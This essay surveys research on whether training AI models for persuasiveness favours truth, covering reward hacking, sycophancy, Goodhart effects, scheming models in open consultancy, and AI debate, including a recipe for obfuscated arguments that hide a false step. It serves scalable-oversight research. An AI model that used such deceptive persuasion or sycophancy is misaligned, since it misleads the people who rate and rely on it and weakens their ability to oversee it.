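# Does Optimizing Arguments for Persuasiveness Also Select for Truth?

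## What it would mean for persuasion to select for truth

Rhetoricians and political philosophers have long asked whether making an argument more persuasive also favours true conclusions over false ones. The question has recently become a practical one in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI models partly on whether people approve of their output. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models argue before an AI judge that knew less than they did. More persuasive models made the judge more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers, but less accurate when one model argued alone.

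Persuasiveness here means how often a speaker's arguments convince a listener, whether or not the conclusion is true.

### How researchers study the question

The judge is the person or model that hears the arguments and decides, usually knowing less than the speakers do. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly after hearing the arguments. To measure it, researchers need ground truth, a correct answer they know independently of the arguments. They usually take it from a test with an answer key. For example, the speakers read a short story that the judge can't see, and the judge answers comprehension questions about it.

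Researchers can measure persuasiveness by counting the judge's verdicts, without knowing the correct answers. That makes it convenient to optimize, especially on questions whose answers nobody knows. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that the best-known experiments used questions with clearly right and wrong answers, while many real questions are much less clear-cut.

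Most of the experiments use one of two arrangements. In a debate, two speakers argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds, and a judge picks an answer. In some versions, one speaker proposes an answer and the other, the critic, assesses or attacks it. In a consultancy, a single speaker argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and no one argues against it. Experimenters usually have the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

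There are also several ways to make a speaker more persuasive. The simplest is best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N candidate arguments, a scorer rates them, and the experimenter keeps the highest-rated one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, developers turn these judgments into a numerical reward, and training changes the model so that it produces high-reward answers more often. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the ratings.

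In either kind of training, the judge's mistakes affect what gets rewarded. Reward hacking means exploiting such mistakes to raise the reward without doing the task better. With a human judge, one form is sycophancy, which means telling people what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Another is writing a convincing defence of a wrong answer.

These mistakes become harder to catch as models improve. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described the problem to Quanta Magazine: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. If persuasion selects for truth, developers can keep using human approval as a training signal after the models know more than the people rating them. If it doesn't, the same training will produce errors that both the raters and the users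 who rely on the models to think something through will have trouble noticing.

### The disagreement before AI

Aristotle wrote in *Rhetoric* that true and just things have "a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites", so when a court decides wrongly, the speakers who had the better case are to blame for losing it. He thought that the facts do not support both sides equally well, and that what is true is practically always easier to prove and to believe.

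Aristotle thought, though, that some people cannot follow instruction, so a speaker has to persuade them with notions everybody already holds. He also thought that jurors listen for their own satisfaction and give in to the disputants because they are deciding other people's affairs, whereas citizens in an assembly guard against irrelevant talk because their own interests are at stake. He compared moving a juror to anger or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approved of courts that forbade speakers to stray from the point.

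Plato had made the pessimistic case some decades earlier, in his dialogue *Gorgias*. The orator Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into treatment when their own doctors had failed, and that an orator could beat a doctor in a contest before an assembly for the post of physician. Socrates distinguishes persuasion that gives people knowledge, such as the teaching of arithmetic, from persuasion that gives them only belief. Gorgias agrees that rhetoric in the law courts produces only belief. He also concedes that the orator is more persuasive than the doctor only among people who know no medicine. Socrates concludes that an orator doesn't need to know the truth, only a way to seem more knowledgeable than the experts to people who are ignorant of the subject. The argument depends on the listeners' ignorance, and judges in the AI experiments are usually ignorant of the subject too.

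John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. He trusted open debate instead, because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience if someone presents them with the facts and arguments. In his view, we are entitled to act on a belief when everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has succeeded.

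Mill, however, listed the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution among the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat to one another. He pointed out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will generally rediscover it until one of its reappearances falls in a tolerant period. This advantage works over centuries, so it is little help in predicting how any one argument will go. Mill also believed that open argument does the most good for calm bystanders, and that very few people can judge well between two sides when only one has an advocate. In the terms of the AI experiments, he expected judges to do worse with consultancy than with debate.

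In his 2017 essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander introduced useful terms for this disagreement. A symmetric weapon works equally well for both sides, while an asymmetric one works better for the "good guys", by whom he mostly means the people who are right. He counted violence, rhetoric and documentaries as symmetric. A health agency can film a moving story about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man who got cancer from asbestos. On his account, a side that relies on such weapons wins about half the time, by luck. He considered logical debate asymmetric, but only among charitable, intelligent and wise people, and he allowed that those conditions might never occur in real life.

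He later worried, in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, that on some questions the asymmetry favours the wrong answer, because the easy arguments mostly support it and the difficult ones support the right answer. People who study such a question will first move away from the truth, and may never learn enough to move back towards it. One of his examples is US congressional pay. He thinks a large rise would pay for itself many times over through better decisions, but he expects to lose that argument on Twitter or daytime television, where an opponent can object in five seconds to giving millionaires more money.

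### Three claims about truth and persuasion

The idea that truth wins arguments covers at least three separate claims.

- True claims are easier to argue for. Of two equally skilled speakers, the one defending the true claim persuades more often. The size of the gap is the truth advantage. Aristotle believed in a large one. A symmetric weapon has a truth advantage of zero, and Alexander's later worry is that the figure can be negative.
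- The truth advantage grows as speakers become more skilled. Without this, a healthy advantage among today's speakers promises little about better ones.
- Judges end up more accurate than they would have been with no arguments at all.

An invented example shows how persuasiveness and truth can diverge. A judge faces questions with two possible answers and gets 70% of them right without help. A single speaker then argues for one of the answers. The 80% and 60% in the second row come from an illustration in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025).

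| Speaker | Judge accepts a true claim | Judge accepts a false claim | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy if half the speakers defend the truth | Judge accuracy if one in five does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 70% | 70% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% | 48% |
| Skilled | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 62.5% | 43% |

With ordinary speakers, half of whom defend the truth, the judge accepts 80% of the true claims and rejects 40% of the false ones. The judge is therefore right 60% of the time, which is less often than if the judge had heard nobody. Truth still has an advantage, and it grows with the speakers' skill.

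The explanation is that the judge already favored the true answer. Without hearing any arguments, this judge picks the true answer 70% of the time and the false one 30% of the time. An ordinary speaker raises the true answer's rate by 10 points when arguing for it, and the false answer's rate by 30 points when arguing for that one. The arguments therefore help the false answer more, and the true answer stays ahead only because it started ahead. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts as correct, doubles from 30% to 60%.

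In the last column, most speakers have a reason to defend a false claim. In this case, greater skill lowers judge accuracy from 48% to 43%, even though the truth advantage widens, because most of the extra skill goes into defending false claims.

Adding an opponent removes this dependence on who happens to be speaking. In a debate the judge hears both answers defended, so accepting the true one means rejecting the false one. If the debaters are equally skilled, the judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the truth advantage, however many speakers are dishonest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the underlying point about debates in which copies of one model argue simultaneously: the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy defends the true answer. But a debate improves on the unaided judge's accuracy only if the truth advantage is large enough, which for the judge in the table means more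 than 40 points.

A judge can also gain from speakers when truth has no advantage. The same paper describes a judge who believes whatever the speaker says, paired with a speaker who chooses which answer to argue for. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a completely credulous judge would score above 90%. But this judge would have believed wrong answers just as readily, so the accuracy comes entirely from the speaker's tendency to choose correct answers. Comparisons with an unaided judge have a further weakness when the speakers have read something the judge has not, because the judge may improve simply from the information in the arguments.

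### Choosing claims and choosing arguments

Gorgias boasted that he had talked patients into treatment. A doctor had already decided what they should do, so Gorgias supplied only the arguments. He also boasted that an orator could talk his way into a physician's post, but in that case the orator chooses the conclusion as well.

Selection for persuasiveness can act on a model's answers or on the arguments it gives for them. In a typical best-of-N experiment, it acts on the arguments. The experimenter assigns the model an answer, the model writes, say, sixteen defences of it, and the scorer keeps the most convincing one. This selection cannot make the model's answer correct, because the experimenter chose the answer beforehand. It helps the judge find the truth only if having sixteen attempts improves the case for true answers more than the case for false ones.

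When speakers choose their own claims, even a modest truth advantage can be enough for persuasion to select for truth. For example, the judge believes the ordinary speaker in the table 80% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false. If a coin toss decides which answer the speaker defends, the judge is right 60% of the time. If the speaker always picks the answer more likely to persuade, it always defends the truth, and the judge is right 80% of the time. The judge's accuracy improves only because the speaker stops making false claims, most of which the judge would still believe.

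Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give a formula for the cases in between. They measure the truth advantage on a logarithmic scale, as d = log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The probability that the speaker defends the true answer is then

e^(d/β) / (1 + e^(d/β)),

where β stands for how loosely the speaker follows the incentive. At β = 1 the speaker defends the truth 57% of the time, and at β = 0.1 about 95% of the time. As β approaches zero the figure approaches 100%, and a very large β amounts to tossing a coin.

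A speaker optimized to persuade a judge will reliably defend the true answer only on questions where the judge finds it easier to accept than the false one. Where the false answer is easier to accept, the same speaker will defend it just as reliably. Truth can therefore have an advantage on average even if the speaker is always wrong on some group of questions. This can happen without the speaker intending to deceive anyone or even knowing which answer is true, because the speaker only has to follow the judge's verdicts.

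In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues assigned answers to the speakers in some tests and let a speaker choose in others. They describe consultancy with assigned answers as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their free-choice tests measure whether a model that already favours a wrong answer can persuade a weaker judge to accept it.

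Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, defends letting the AI choose which answer to argue for, even if it may be scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. His condition is that developers train the AI to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This training penalizes the AI whenever it defends an answer that the judge finds harder to believe. The amount of protection again depends on which answers the judge finds easy to believe.

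Ordinary RLHF mixes the two kinds of selection. People rate a whole response, so a model can earn more approval either by switching to an answer that is easier to defend or by defending its existing answer more skilfully. Switching favours truth when correct answers are easier to defend to the raters. More skilful defence favours truth only if it raises approval of correct answers more than incorrect ones. A developer cannot tell from rising approval alone which of these has happened.

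## How selection for convincingness acts on a single speaker

When a speaker keeps whichever of its arguments the judge likes best, some of the gain in approval comes from better reasoning and some from things like confidence, length or flattery. A simple statistical model estimates how much comes from each. Suppose the judge gives every argument a score S = q + e, where q is its soundness and e is its appeal for reasons unrelated to soundness. With best-of-N, the speaker generates N arguments and keeps the one with the highest S.

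### When appeal is independent of soundness

Suppose first that q and e are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. The expected soundness of an argument with score S is then

S × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. They interpret it as optimization dividing its effort between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

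If soundness has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of 2, their variances are 1 and 4, so soundness accounts on average for a fifth of any score. The score has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning argument has an expected score of about 3.95 and an expected soundness of about 0.79. Four fifths of the expected gain is appeal, but the winning argument is still sounder on average than one picked at random. With 1,000 arguments, the expected soundness rises to about 1.45.

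This happens even though the scorer rates the sounder of two random arguments higher only about 65% of the time. The danger in this case is that someone will read the rise in the score as a rise in soundness and overestimate the improvement fivefold.

The model fits a judge whose errors come from tastes, such as a liking for short sentences, that sound and unsound arguments can satisfy equally well. As long as q and e are independent, whatever their distributions, selection cannot make arguments less sound on average than random choice would, because the sounder of two equally appealing arguments gets the higher score.

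### When the judge makes rare, enormous errors

However, selecting for convincingness can stop favoring truth when a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. For example, the judge might misjudge most arguments slightly but occasionally find nonsense overwhelmingly convincing.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error e is heavy-tailed and soundness q has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected soundness of arguments above a score threshold approaches the average for all arguments as the threshold rises. A very high score is then most likely due to a huge error, so it is almost no evidence of soundness. With normally distributed errors, a huge error is so improbable that a very high score probably reflects some soundness as well. More generally, if the errors have tails lighter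 than an exponential curve and soundness has no upper limit, expected soundness grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Developers often penalize a model in training for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can reach an arbitrarily high average score by very rarely producing an output with an extreme score, while otherwise behaving almost exactly as before. Best-of-N is less vulnerable to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of reward distributions, the score best-of-N can reach grows only as a power of log N.

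The problem may become visible only after a great deal of selection. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-N selection with up to 512 candidates and several kinds of error. When the errors had the heaviest tails, quality rose and then fell. With one much milder heavy-tailed distribution, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average.

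Whether real judges make errors of this kind is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They tested one of them on text written by a language model, and its scores looked roughly normally distributed. The scores for random strings were more ambiguous in one case. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found none extreme enough to cause the catastrophe, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

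### When unsound arguments please more

Independence is a doubtful assumption for persuasion. A speaker who does not have to stick to the facts can say whatever the audience would most like to hear, so less sound arguments may have more appeal. The expected soundness of an argument with score S is then

S × (Var(q) + Cov(q,e)) / Var(S),

where Cov(q,e), the covariance, is negative when sounder arguments tend to be less appealing. If Var(q) + Cov(q,e) < 0, selecting for a higher score makes arguments less sound. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 again, this happens when the correlation between soundness and appeal is below −0.5. At −0.75, the best of 16 has an expected score of about 2.50 and an expected soundness of about −0.62, which is worse than a random argument. The reversal is possible only if appeal varies more than soundness does. Otherwise, what soundness adds to the score outweighs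 the appeal it costs.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where further optimization is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If the errors in judging soundness by convincingness are heavy-tailed and independent of soundness, selecting too hard for convincingness can undo earlier gains, but the selected arguments are still no less sound on average than randomly chosen ones. If the errors have a sufficiently negative covariance with soundness, even picking the more convincing of two arguments yields a less sound argument on average than picking at random.

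Persuasiveness and accuracy may be negatively related in political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers used a reward model to make chat models more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose by 2.32 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. Both changes are small, and the accuracy figure covers individual claims in a conversation, which can be false even when the conclusion is right.

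Developers have some control over how persuasiveness relates to truth. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour became substantially more common when reinforcement learning rewarded a model only for shifting a listener's beliefs, whether by acceptable means or not. The model could become both better behaved and more persuasive when it was given explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that also depended on its conduct.

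The relation can also differ from one question to the next. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how best-of-N changes the frequency of any behaviour, without assuming that scores are normal or that errors simply add to quality. The change is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where g is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and U is the share of the model's ordinary answers that score no higher than this one. Raising U to the power N−1 gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring answers when N is large. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among them.

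One test of this used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N made the model agree with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others. The same scorer therefore selected for truth on some questions and for falsehood on others, which an overall average could hide.

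### When the scorer fails only at the top

A scorer can also be right about ordinary arguments and wrong about the ones that score highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with a 49% chance of appearing. Their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6, and the scorer ranks them correctly, at 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears only 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its score to 0.64. Best-of-N then gives these results:

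| N | Chance of selecting the rare output | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.40 |

Selecting the most convincing of a few outputs helps, because the choice is usually between the two common outputs. With many outputs to choose from, the rare one is almost certain to appear, and it is selected whenever it appears. A test on a handful of typical outputs would probably miss this problem.

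Gui and colleagues prove that something similar happens, even with normally distributed errors, when the judge's errors vary most for the worst arguments. Most bad arguments may then be unconvincing, but a few are more convincing than anything an honest speaker could write. In one simulation, quality eventually fell even though the scorer's ranking accuracy was 83%.

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they had a large reward model play the part of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the curve

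d(α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this curve using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their errors reduced the gold score less.

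Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike any in the smaller model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors in that experiment depended on quality, because the reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

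Later work found the pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that learn directly from people's preferences, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect score inevitably lowers quality, and proposes ways to choose a moderate amount of selection.

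Better data about the judge's preferences helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is a limit on how far the optimized model may move from the original. If data is the bottleneck, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40% when M starts at 600. They liken the whole process to choosing among draws from a normal distribution using noisy feedback, which is close to the model at the start of this section.

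At modest levels of selection, cases where the top-scoring answers are less accurate than average may be uncommon. Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 candidate answers per question and an independent check of correctness. In six of them, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the answers as a whole. All six involved writing computer code rather than answering mathematics, science or general-knowledge questions. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. These data don't rule out failures in the other tasks with more candidates per question.

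The experiments by Gao et al. and Aouad et al. measure how well a small model imitates a judge. They leave out the judge's own mistakes, such as people choosing an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. A reward model that copied human approval perfectly would copy those mistakes too, and more data of the same kind would not remove them.

### When the speaker must defend a fixed claim

When a speaker has to defend an assigned answer, even a sounder argument doesn't make the answer any truer. The judge needs to know how much being convinced should count as evidence, and can use Bayes' rule to work this out.

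Suppose a speaker's arguments convince the judge of 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the judge comes to believe 90 true and 50 false. A claim the judge believes is therefore true with probability 90/140, or 64%. Now suppose the speaker optimizes its arguments until they convince the judge of 99% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones. The probability falls to 99/194, or 51%, barely above the 50% chance that a claim was true before the judge heard any argument.

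The true claims had only 10 percentage points left to gain, while the false ones had 50. If the judge's reactions to different arguments are independent and the speaker can keep any argument that works, repeated attempts quickly narrow the gap between them. With two attempts, at least one succeeds for 99% of true claims and 75% of false ones. With four, the figures are almost 100% and 94%.

An argument's failure to convince the judge is equally strong evidence against the claim before and after optimization, but it becomes much rarer. The judge rejects 10 true claims and 50 false ones before optimization, and 1 true claim and 5 false ones afterwards, so five out of six rejected claims are false in both cases. A judge who accepts every convincing claim is right 70% of the time before optimization and 52% afterwards. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a decline in the same direction with a lone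 AI speaker. A judge who doesn't know about the optimization will also keep treating a convincing argument as 64% reliable.

This calculation fits advocates who don't choose their side, such as a lawyer or a consultant with an assigned answer. It assumes the judge learns nothing from an argument except whether it was convincing. A judge who can check a proof or look up a quotation has evidence that doesn't weaken as the speaker tries more drafts. For example, if the judge can catch a third of false claims however well the speaker presents them, speakers can get at most 67% of false claims accepted. If the judge also accepts 99% of true claims, a convincing claim would still be true about 60% of the time.

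How much a listener should discount the claims that the judge cannot check depends on how many arguments the speaker tried and how well the speaker could predict the judge's reactions. A listener who hears only the winning argument usually knows neither.

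## What the theory of AI debate proves and where it fails

An equally skilled opponent can help a listener by pointing out flaws in a speaker's argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI models argue before a human judge and training them to win. They proved that if the judge makes no mistakes and both models play perfectly, debate gives correct answers even to questions far too hard for the judge alone. Later theory mostly concerns debaters and judges who fall short of this ideal.

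### The debate game

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are usually copies of one model, see a question. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the debate and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by holding back. After training, developers can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

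Nobody assigns the answers, so training acts on the debaters' choice of claims as well as on their arguments.

In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it is warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she loses. She also loses if she switches to Hawaii, because Bali was already enough to refute her claim that Alaska was best.

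The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge branching tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path can still be good evidence about the whole tree. Alice would have raised a better objection to Bali than the passport if there were one, so once Bob has answered that objection, the judge can reasonably accept Bali. This reasoning works only if Alice is good at finding objections.

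### Why an opponent extends what a judge can check

To prove results about the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, a rough standard for what computers can feasibly do. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The range of yes-or-no questions the judge can settle then depends on who is speaking. In the table, q is the question, each x or y is a statement by a debater, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

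| Arrangement | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | H(q) | P |
| One speaker | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| One speaker and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Debate with polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

A single speaker can settle a question only by giving the judge something to check. If the question is whether a delivery van can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 miles, the speaker can show the judge a route, and the judge can add up the distances. But if the speaker claims that a certain route is the shortest possible, the judge would have to rule out every other route, and there may be no short way to do that. An opponent who wants to win and can search every route solves this problem, because if the opponent fails to produce a shorter route, none exists.

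Each further turn adds another layer of this kind. With enough turns, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues also show how a debate could count prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number, which takes about 20 splits. The judge only has to check the sums and test whether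 that number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the correct total, because Bob then has no false figure to point to.

### What the proof assumes

A single error by the judge can undo this result. Suppose the judge thinks that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Alice can again claim 78,499 primes and, at every split, put the extra one in the half that contains 91. All her other figures are correct, so Bob has to follow her to 91, where the judge's mistake wins her the whole debate. The theorem excludes this case because its judge is chosen to suit the problem and always applies the final test correctly.

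The proof also assumes perfect players. To find the false half, Bob has to know how many primes it contains. He can count them if the range stops at a million, but no real computer could count them if the range extended to numbers hundreds of digits long.

For human judges and real models, Irving and colleagues rely instead on the premise that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, an honest debater has an advantage over an equally skilled liar. They call the premise empirical and say it may hold in some settings but not others. One reason to believe it is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

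Some lies could be harder to refute. The judge may already believe the lie, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. A refutation may depend on a concept the judge doesn't understand. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, so no single disputed point decides them. Experiments have given mixed results. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 human verdicts went to the debater exploiting a cognitive bias.

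### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The premise can fail even when the judge never makes a mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the faulty step. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

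They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false; otherwise it is the first. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so they don't know which assertion to attack. Alice can then defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way with a new statement, which gives four steps, one of them false. After seven rounds she has 128 steps, and still only one is false.

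Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, one of which is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he has a quick method for answering such questions. But he knows only that each step has a 1% chance of being false. If he challenges one at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100, and Alice will win.

Suppose an honest Alice gives an argument with a hundred sound steps, and a dishonest Bob insists that one of them is false but says he can't tell which. The judge would hear almost the same debate if one of Alice's steps really were false and an honest Bob couldn't find it. If the judge starts out thinking the two situations equally likely and checks ten steps at random without finding an error, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 47%. After 50 clean checks it is still 33%. If the judge instead lets Bob challenge one step and accepts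 the argument whenever that step is sound, the judge will accept every true claim and 99% of false ones.

This problem doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem, which assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and would therefore find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can choose a number X and claim both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. An opponent who could reliably tell which claim was false could use that ability to find the factors. No known method lets an ordinary computer do that in a reasonable time.

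Barnes and Christiano concluded that once the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is essentially NP with a judge who can use randomness. The opponent therefore adds very little to what one speaker could achieve.

The judge might be able to recognize obfuscated arguments and refuse to accept them. Barnes and Christiano thought this would work for RSA-2048, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. They saw no comparable way to recognize the obfuscated physics arguments. Those were long and a single error would invalidate them, but the same could be true of honest arguments. A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having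 solved many similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument that a layperson can check.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about that work, explains the simplest version. Alice writes out every step of her computation. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it, asking a person at most one question.

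The post's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Deciding whether each study has clear methodological flaws could take hundreds of human judgments. In the debate, Alice predicts all of them, Bob picks the prediction he considers worst, and a person checks only that one. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is, and the honest debater does at most a logarithmic factor more work than the original task requires. If people don't always give the same answer, Alice predicts a probability, and the debaters toss coins together to select an answer so that she can't choose the outcome she prefers.

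The guarantee requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest Bob can then check all hundred steps and find the bad one. But a model may know something because it has picked up patterns from an enormous amount of text, and an argument for it that people could check step by step might be about as long as the text itself.

Expanding only the disputed part of an argument makes it much shorter, but also makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each breaks down into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing out everything takes a million steps. If Bob first picks one of the 1,000 and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000, but Bob may have to choose without either debater knowing which steps are true.

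The 2024 post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims she can. In the RSA case, he could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This works only if Bob can invent problems that he knows the answers to and that look just like the ones in the debate. The post gives a counterexample, based on a cryptographic hash function, where inventing such a problem is as hard as solving one.

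*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the bad step. Under certain conditions, it lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarizes how it works. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks the subclaim where she thinks his estimate is furthest off, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check. Alice gains by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong.

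In the hundred-step case, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being true. A dishonest Alice doesn't know which step is false either. That protected her in the earlier game, but here it stops her from winning, because she can't expect to gain by challenging Bob's estimates.

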